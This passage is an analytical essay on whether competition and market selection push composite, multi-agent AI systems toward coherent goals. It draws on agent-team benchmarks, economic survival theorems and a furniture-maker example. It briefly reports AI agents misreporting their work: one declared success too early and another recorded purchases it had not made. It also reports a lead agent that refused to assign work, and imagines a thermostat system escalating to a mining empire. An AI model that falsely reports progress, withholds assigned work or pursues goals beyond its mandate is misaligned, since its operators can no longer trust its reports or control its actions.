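| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but this is a poor guide to any particular task. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and used up its budget on messages. The furniture maker might therefore do better with several agents that each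 investigate a different supplier, but worse if it divided a single order among agents when each step depends on the last.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents begin to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. Better models will pass that point on more tasks, as Shah's argument would predict. But the threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it predicts little more than a third of the variation in performance. Teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks, even though single agents succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

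Coordinators limited the damage from errors. By a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, agents that worked separately multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Many earlier studies made teams look better than they were. A team of five agents that talks for two rounds calls the model about ten times, and researchers often compared it with a single agent that called the model once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent, the team's advantage disappeared in 53 once the single agent could make several attempts and combine them. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents given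 several attempts or a matched budget.

In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, debate between five agents made their answers worse. Across 14 pairings of models and tests, a simple majority vote on the agents' answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time before they debated, compared with 71.5 per cent after the debate. A single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time.

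Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that when all the agents have the same information, messages between them can't add any. The messages can still help a model think for longer, but so can other uses of the same computing power. A supplier component and a budget component that read different databases can give each other new information, unlike five copies with the same data, but they must still pass it on and use it properly. In a test that split the evidence among debating agents, the agents did worse than random guessing.

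Dividing a task can help when one agent has too much to keep track of. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with five team designs on questions that require several facts. When both were allowed the same amount of reasoning, single agents matched or beat the teams unless something sufficiently impaired their use of the information they were given.

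These comparisons support Ngo and Shah on tasks that one agent can keep track of alone, and Drexler on tasks that divide naturally. They don't measure how much conflicting goals hurt performance, because every agent in a team was trying to complete the same task. When the teams did worse than single agents, it was because agents duplicated work and failed to pass on information. A composite with separate goals would have those problems as well as the ones caused by its conflicting goals.

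### Hundreds of agents with one task

Developers have since built much larger teams of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor used hundreds of agents to write a web browser in January 2026. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. Fortune (2026) said this kind of project could take a human team months.

The first design gave all the agents equal status and a shared file where they recorded what they were doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and many held the lock too long or forgot to release it, which slowed twenty agents to the pace of two or three. Even without locks, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

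Concentrating the work in one agent failed too. In a later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin says that a single agent asked to build the browser lost track and declared success far too early. In another design, workers wrote most of the code while one lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. The lead agent would stop at random, refuse to hand out more than a few tasks, or do the work itself.

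In the design that worked, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can assign parts to subplanners, which can divide them further. Workers complete single tasks without information about the rest of the system, then report to the planner that requested the work. Cursor also uses different models for different roles, but all the components serve the same project.

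Cursor's engineers chose to leave some inconsistency in place. They removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. When they required every change to be free of errors, one typo could halt the system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. They accepted a small, steady rate of errors instead, and suggested a final round of repairs before release. Premise 4 is that builders repair inconsistencies to stop the losses they cause, but in this case repairing every error caused larger losses than leaving some in place.

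Agents can also share a project without having a unified goal. When Lin's instructions told the agents to implement web standards, they spent time on obscure features that hardly anyone uses. They gave speed too little weight until he added explicit instructions and time limits. The agents had no complete set of priorities for trading speed against features, and Lin supplied the missing ones only where the results disappointed him.

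Lin's accounts have no control group, and Cursor changed models while it changed the design, so we can't tell from them how much the planner contributed. Other evidence suggests that large teams are hard to run efficiently. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised against multi-agent systems because agents working in parallel make unstated choices about style and how to handle unusual cases. In April 2026, it announced that it now used them for a few specific purposes (Cognition, 2026).

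### The shop that acquired a manager

Anthropic's experiment with a small office shop comes closer to the furniture maker's situation, because the staff who used the shop kept trying to take advantage of it. In the first phase, a single agent called Claudius ran the whole shop, but its choices were still inconsistent and it lost money. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claudius turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. Customers also talked it into discounts, and it went back to offering discount codes within days of announcing that it would abolish them.

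Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes several repairs that the company and its partner Andon Labs tried. They made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request, as a form of consistency check. They gave it records of its customers and orders, and made sure it could always see what it had paid for its stock. They also added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and ruled on requests for special treatment. A third agent took over custom clothing and gifts. Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare.

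Anthropic considers the procedures among the most effective changes and says the tools helped a lot. The manager helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the manager approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits.

This may have moved the loss instead of stopping it. If the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, it would have been giving up $300. With 80 per cent fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give up $340. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. A component that approves decisions does little good if it makes the same mistakes as the components it supervises.

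The clothing agent was more successful, and Anthropic credits the clear division of roles. So the repairs that seem to have worked best were a procedure, better records and a further division of labour, none of which merged any goals. But the evidence is weak, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and kept changing the set-up.

The shop also supports the critics' answer about unknown faults. Staff grew tired of asking for discounts largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another employee convinced Claudius that a colleague had won an election to run the business. Neither trick depended on conflict between the agents, so giving them identical goals would not have stopped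 either one.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs went on to run shops and cafés with a lead agent and sub-agents for purchasing, customers and deliveries. When about 25 journalists tested another of its agents with dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the items were due. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

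### Why customers may prefer limited agents

A builder who could make a fully unified agent might not find many buyers for it. Grace argues that people want an AI with goals because it saves them from working out each step themselves, and that a system far short of a utility maximiser can do this. She imagines a system made of a huge number of rules, such as "move north when in the hallway". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier, and nothing in it would push it to become more coherent.

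If users can't specify exactly what they want, an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal very consistently will cause them trouble. Grace therefore expects the most profitable design to stop well short of full utility maximisation. Her evidence is the informal observation that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. She also expects the market to produce more goal-directed agents than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who didn't buy them.

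Ngo's point about the redundant chief executive counts against limiting agents, since a limited agent needs someone to direct it and that person's time costs money. But suppose a fully unified purchasing system would save the furniture maker another 0.1 per cent of its spending, or $5,000 a month. If it places even one unwanted $600,000 order that the company can't cancel or resell, the loss equals ten years of those savings.

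## How strongly and how fast markets remove inconsistent competitors

If nobody repairs an inconsistent composite, competition might still remove it, because the company that runs it earns less than its rivals and has less to invest. How long this takes depends mainly on the size of the loss. Suppose two companies are identical except that one loses a fraction d of its wealth every month through inconsistency. After t months, the ratio of its wealth to its rival's has shrunk by a factor of (1 − d)^t, so the ratio halves every

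ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

months.

| Monthly loss | Months until the ratio halves | Months until it falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 46,049 |

The furniture maker was losing $10,000 a month to late rejections and supplier cycles. If it owns $50 million in buildings, machines and stock, that is 0.02 per cent of its wealth each month, and the ratio would take almost 289 years to halve. With the $20,000 check in place, it would lose only $500 a month, and the ratio would take almost 5,800 years to halve.

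Customers could act faster than this. If the furniture maker sells $10 million worth a month, a rival without the loss could charge 0.1 per cent less and earn the same profit. That is 50 cents off a $500 table. Few shoppers would notice the difference, but price-comparison software might detect it.

Small advantages elsewhere cancel the effect. A company that loses 1 per cent of its wealth a month keeps pace with its rival if better designs or a better location make its wealth grow about 1.01 per cent a month faster. Outside money can also keep it in business. If the company would break even without the loss and its owner adds $10,000 a month, its wealth settles at $1 million, where the loss equals the subsidy. If the loss is only 0.1 per cent a month, the same subsidy supports a company worth $10 million.

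Luck can hide the loss for a long time. Suppose chance alone makes the two companies' monthly growth differ with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A loss of 1 per cent a month then takes 25 months to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated luck, and a loss of 0.1 per cent takes 2,500 months, or 208 years. In either case, the inconsistent company still has about one chance in six of being ahead at that point.

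### What a firm needs to survive

Economists first used this kind of selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics had objected that managers lack the information to do so. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts Milton Friedman's 1953 reply that managers need not calculate anything. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand if it happens to act as though it were maximising profit, and will otherwise lose resources and need outside money to continue.

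*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that a firm needs to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and that it only has to be better than its actual competitors to do so. Similarly, the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. If every furniture maker buys timber through an inconsistent composite, none of them falls behind because of it, and the market can't favour a coherent system until somebody offers one.

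Alchian also thought that survivors need not know why they survived. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the people on that road are still travelling. If someone moves the petrol to another road, a different group keeps going, although nobody has changed route. This kind of selection favours whatever suits present conditions, so, as Omohundro observed, it does not remove flaws that nobody is currently exploiting.

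Long survival doesn't prove that a method is good either, because it can come from luck. Alchian cites an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would remain after a thousand years. A purchasing system that has made money for three years may also have been lucky.

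Because firms can't easily tell skill from luck, Alchian expected them to copy whatever successful firms have in common. This could spread an inconsistent design as easily as a coherent one. If the most profitable retailer uses a composite with conflicting components, its rivals may buy the same one. Trial and error can also miss better designs. Alchian compares it to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to go down first. A firm could similarly get stuck with a heavily patched composite if replacing it would make purchasing worse for a year before making it better.

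Later work questioned whether profit-maximisers survive at all. Blume and Easley's survey describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a profit-maximising firm maximises the expected value of its discounted dividends. Such a firm will almost certainly fail eventually, because money it has paid out to shareholders can't cover later losses. Firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the firms left after a long time will be ones that didn't maximise profits. Blume and Easley had found in a different model that only profit-maximisers survive. Market selection therefore depends on how firms fail and who finances them, and it may favour behaviour that firms' owners don't want.

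### Selection among people with different beliefs

The most exact results concern traders who disagree about the future. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among traders who are equally patient and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately become the richest, and the market drives out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with a Pareto-optimal outcome and a bounded supply of goods. In these economies, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

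Their 2008 survey combines patience and accuracy in a survival index. For events that follow the same probabilities in every period, it is

ln β − Σ p(s) · ln [p(s) / q(s)].

Here β is the trader's discount factor (a measure of patience), p(s) is the true probability of event s, and q(s) is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing.

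Suppose timber prices rise in half of all months, and two equally patient companies bet on them every month. If each divides its stake in proportion to its beliefs, the gap between their indices is the average rate at which the less accurate company's wealth falls relative to the other's. The table shows how long a mistaken company's wealth takes to halve relative to that of a company with the right forecast.

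| Believed chance of a rise | Gap in the index | Months to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0002 | 3,465 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 138 |
| 60% | 0.0204 | 34 |
| 70% | 0.0872 | 8 |

An error of ten percentage points costs about a hundred times as much as an error of one point. The market therefore removes bad forecasters within a few years but takes centuries to remove slightly bad ones.

A company patient enough to reinvest more can outgrow one with more accurate beliefs. If the accurate company reinvests 96 cents of every dollar each month and the one that believes in a 60 per cent chance reinvests 99, the mistaken company has the higher index, and the accurate one's relative wealth halves about every 67 months.

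Some differences wear off too slowly to have a fixed halving time. Blume and Easley consider traders who start without knowing the true probabilities and learn them by Bayes' rule. A trader who has to estimate more quantities learns more slowly and eventually vanishes. But with one extra quantity to estimate, its relative wealth shrinks only in rough proportion to one over the square root of time. If it falls by half between month 100 and month 400, the next halving takes until month 1,600.

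These results support the critics of composites less than they seem to, because nearly all the traders in them are already coherent. Each has one set of probabilities and maximises expected utility. The market removes those whose probabilities are wrong, so it can remove a coherent company that is consistently mistaken about timber.

Blume and Easley also studied traders who follow fixed rules that need not come from any preferences. The market favours the traders whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. Some expected-utility maximisers don't maximise this rate, so they can lose to traders whose rules no rational preferences would produce. An inconsistent composite that reinvests more than its rivals could win in the same way.

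Scott Condie's work, which the survey also describes, is closer to the case of a composite whose components disagree. His traders hold a whole set of forecasts and judge each investment by the forecast that makes it look worst, which breaks the rules of expected-utility theory. If the economy's total output is certain, such traders can survive alongside expected-utility maximisers with correct beliefs, although they have no effect on prices in the long run. If total output is uncertain and the truth lies well inside their range of forecasts, they vanish, because they either refuse profitable risks or take risks as if their most pessimistic forecast were true. Competition can therefore remove this kind of incoherence, but only where caution puts traders at a disadvantage.

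### Why complete markets matter

The theorems assume complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that might affect them. An accurate trader gets richer by taking the other side of a mistaken trader's bets. If no market exists for those bets, the mistaken trader may lose nothing from the mistake or even gain from it.

Blume and Easley give an example of two investors who buy the same asset. One knows that it returns $2 for every dollar invested, and the other believes it returns $3. The optimist saves more because saving looks more rewarding to them. If the two start with equal wealth, the accurate investor has only 2.5 per cent of their combined wealth by the tenth period. A security that let the accurate investor bet on the return would reverse the result.

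The furniture maker's competitors have no such security to trade, so they can't bet that its budget component will reject the next large order after the deposit has gone out. They can only sell better or cheaper furniture, and they gain only the business that the furniture maker loses through its mistake. Most markets in which composites operate are incomplete in this sense.

Even in complete markets, if total output grows without limit, survival also depends on how traders value extra consumption, including when they are equally patient. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) finds a similar effect without growth in total output, in markets with so many traders that each is tiny. With the right preferences, a trader who expects high returns along the paths that seem likely may save enough to improve its chances of survival.

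### Mistaken traders who take more risk

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) makes the best-known case that mistaken traders can outcompete rational investors. The mistaken traders in the model underestimate how much returns vary, so they take too much risk and earn higher average returns than rational investors. They also consume more, yet with a probability close to one they eventually hold most of the wealth. De Long and colleagues conclude that the case against such traders' long-run survival is less clear-cut than people commonly suppose.

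Blume and Easley have two objections. First, prices in the model are fixed from outside. If mistaken traders came to dominate a market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders could profit from them. Second, a group's average result can differ from a typical member's.

Suppose each trader has a separate coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a correct bet pays double. An accurate trader puts 60 cents of each dollar on heads and 40 on tails, and ends with $1.20 after heads or 80 cents after tails. An overconfident trader who believes that heads has a 75 per cent chance puts 75 cents on heads and 25 on tails, and ends with $1.50 or 50 cents.

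| | Accurate | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Average after one toss | $1.04 | $1.10 |
| Average after ten tosses | $1.48 | $2.59 |
| After six heads and four tails | $1.22 | $0.71 |

The overconfident traders do better on average because a few win nearly every toss and become extremely rich, but the typical one loses money. Blume and Easley show that with any fixed number of traders, every overconfident one eventually falls behind, so the group does too. The group dominates forever only in a calculation that takes the number of traders to infinity before taking time to infinity.

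That describes the eventual outcome, but not the first few years. A large enough group of overconfident traders can hold a growing share of the wealth for a long time before it declines, because a lucky few raise the group's average. AI systems may benefit less from this than people. Companies that use copies of the same composite would place many of the same bets, so a single bad run would hurt all of them.

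### How competition protects inconsistent buyers

So far, the furniture maker has dealt with only one broker, who takes $3 a lap. If several brokers know about the cycle, they will undercut one another. If reassigning a contract costs a broker 5 cents, competition could push the fee for each swap from $1 toward 5 cents, and a lap would cost the company about 15 cents. The company would still have the same cycle in its preferences, but its incentive to remove the cycle would be about one-twentieth as large.

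Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive economy, consumers whose preferences change over time never make a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even if a monopolist could exploit them. The result holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour, including mistaken ones.

*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives an example in which a consumer is due to receive 3, 2 and 1 units of goods over three days. On any day, the consumer gives each later day half the weight of the current one, but on day 1 wrongly expects to weight days 2 and 3 equally when day 2 arrives. The consumer accepts a monopolist's offer of a smoother schedule on day 1, then accepts its offer of a less smooth one on day 2.

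| | With a monopolist | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist leaves the consumer with less on every day. When traders compete, the consumer changes its mind just as often but ends up with what it started with.

The theorem does not cover the furniture maker's voting components, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment, and it does not rule out the ordinary costs of trading. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that once trades cost something, such losses are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. A composite whose components can't predict one another is more like those people than like someone who knows about the inconsistency and plans around it.

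Competition also leaves some bad outcomes in place. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days, trade at competitive prices leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, so nobody has exploited the consumer, but on each day the consumer prefers the original schedule to the final one. A well-designed commitment could have prevented this.

Hidden fees are a more practical problem. Laibson describes a printer that sold for about $30 and used $2,400 worth of ink over four years. Only 3 per cent of buyers in one survey said they had known the ink price per page. Competition lowers the advertised price of such products but may not lower the hidden fee.

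Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide. Half the customers overlook $40 in fees and end up paying them, while the other half spend $5 worth of effort to avoid them. Competing banks charge $80 for the account and break even. The careless customers pay $120, and the careful ones pay $80 plus $5 worth of effort. An honest bank that charged $100 with no fees could explain the other banks' fees to the careless customers, but they would then do better to stay with their current bank and avoid the fees. The honest bank would gain no customers, so no bank has a reason to explain the fees.

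A composite could easily be a careless customer. If one component chooses suppliers by advertised price and another pays for delivery, storage and late changes, no component compares the suppliers' full costs. In the bank example, a careful rival pays $35 a year less for the same service, and the careless customers' fees fund part of that saving. Competition among sellers has widened the gap between the two buyers.

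Sellers also profit when buyers judge quality inconsistently. Laibson reports that when each buyer's errors follow a bell curve, raising the number of sellers from ten to a thousand cuts the mark-up over cost by only about half. With a million sellers, the mark-up is still almost a third of what it is with ten. Ford and colleagues found that a language model can value the same hotel room differently depending on the question it is asked, so more competition among hotels might save the owner of such a model very little money.

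### Why exploiting a mistake can be risky

A true money pump involves no risk to the exploiter, but many attempts to profit from mistakes do. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) models a market in which some traders hold mistaken beliefs that change unpredictably. A rational trader can bet against an overpriced asset by borrowing and selling it, but may have to buy it back after its price has risen further. This risk deters rational traders from betting heavily, so prices can stay wrong even when nothing about the asset itself is uncertain.

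Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out in 1997 that professional traders usually work with other people's money, which makes it even harder for them to correct wrong prices. Suppose inconsistent purchasing systems push the price of oak to $130 when it should be $100, and a fund bets that it will fall. If the price first climbs to $150, the fund's investors see a loss and may withdraw their money, forcing the fund to close its position just when the bet has become most attractive.

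Both arguments apply to mistakes that last for weeks and affect a market price. A composite that quotes incompatible prices for two tickets at the same moment is still open to exploitation, because a trader can buy both at once. A composite whose inconsistency shows only across several months of orders is safer, because its engineers might update the software before a trader finishes the sequence.

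### How much inefficiency firms survive

Firms are composites too, with sales, purchasing and finance departments that often have different goals, and they have long faced market selection. In a 2011 survey of productivity research, Chad Syverson reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile made almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

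These gaps may come from conflict between departments, but also from differences in management, equipment, skills or measurement accuracy. Whatever the cause, markets have left in place inefficiencies far larger than the furniture maker's loss of 0.2 per cent of its materials spending. Board voting, Bales's example of tolerated inconsistency, is a small part of this broader pattern.

Less productive plants are still more likely to close. Syverson's survey also indicates that a plant's relative productivity in one year predicts its relative productivity in the next with a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. At those rates, an average lead or deficit halves in about one to three years. Many weak plants therefore improve, or turn out to have had a bad year, long before a small disadvantage would have forced them to close.

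How much inefficiency survives depends on how easily customers can switch. Ready-mixed concrete sets quickly, so plants can sell it only nearby. Syverson (2004) found that areas with many plants had higher average productivity and smaller gaps between plants, because inefficient plants had more trouble surviving there. This is evidence for the critics of composites, since developers can sell AI services worldwide and distance won't protect inefficient ones. Other barriers might, such as the cost of connecting a new purchasing system to a company's accounts, or the difficulty of finding out which system wastes less.

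### A finite force and an unknown threshold

Even if the market pushes composites toward coherence, it may not push them far enough to matter for safety. Grace argues that any such pressure has a finite strength, so we have to measure how quickly it changes a particular system. We also need to know how goal-directed a system must be before it could cause a disaster. Without both answers, she says, we can't infer from the pressure alone whether it will cause disaster within any particular period.

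She illustrates the range of possibilities with a thermostat. A slightly better thermostat controls the heating with a cleverer algorithm, and an even better one also opens and closes the windows. A system much further along this range upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Customers would pay for the first few improvements, but it is much less clear that they would pay for the last ones, or that a market would reach them by accident.

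If half of a composite's remaining inconsistencies disappeared every year, about one in a thousand would be left after ten years. That would be alarming if mostly consistent choices were enough to make a system dangerous. It might matter little if the system also had to look for new ways to pursue its goal, since correcting its supplier rankings would not make it do that. Grace suggests that judging outcomes consistently and tending to make oneself more consistent may be separate properties. If so, markets could reward the first without producing the second.

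She also describes what the world would look like if the pressure were too weak. Companies trying to build systems without goals of their own would easily succeed. Nobody would have seen an incoherent AI make itself more coherent, and training would never have produced an agent unexpectedly. Systems at least as goal-directed as people would exist, but would form a small part of the economy. These signs are useful, though the first could hold for years while a few customers with unusual needs bought more dangerous systems.

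### Copying and revising AI systems

The history of firms may be a poor guide to the speed of selection among AI systems. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, note that developers can make changes to AI in days that might take an organisation months. A developer can also give the same purchasing system to ten thousand companies, far more than a good manager could run. If customers could tell which product was better, and 10 per cent of a composite's remaining customers switched to it each month, half would be gone in under seven months, however little money the inconsistency cost each of them.

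Faster trading also shortens the times in the first table. A competitor that loses 0.1 per cent per round takes 693 rounds to lose half its relative wealth, which is almost 58 years with monthly rounds but 29 days with hourly ones. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade and negotiate faster than people can. They cite high-frequency trading, where algorithms may exploit small price differences before a person could react, and early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users.

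This argument is strongest for composites that only trade. The furniture maker can't lose money much faster, because it needs only so much timber and each load takes days to arrive. Even if its purchasing system compared suppliers every minute instead of every month, it would place about the same number of orders. A broker could pump it faster only if they could trade contracts without moving any timber.

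A fault in a composite is more profitable to exploit when many companies use copies of that composite. A broker who spends $5,000 to discover a cycle of trades worth $3 a lap would need 1,667 laps to recover the money from one company, but a single lap at each of 10,000 companies would bring in $30,000. However, the developer can fix every copy with one update. That update may only patch the fault without unifying the components' goals, so copying also makes it cheaper to leave those goals separate.

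Trivedi and colleagues describe a further limit on exploitation. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the faster they change that behaviour, and the pattern stops being profitable. In their example, AI systems make phantom bookings at restaurants, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Similarly, a broker who leads each company through one losing round of trades a year may keep the income for longer than one who runs a thousand rounds in an afternoon.

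Rapid revision can even weaken selection by wealth. If a developer replaces a composite every six months, an inconsistency that costs its user 0.1 per cent a month costs only 0.6 per cent before the next version arrives. The loss can keep growing only if the new version has the same flaw, which depends on what the developer tests and what customers complain about. Customers may not complain about a fault that costs them 50 cents on a $500 table.
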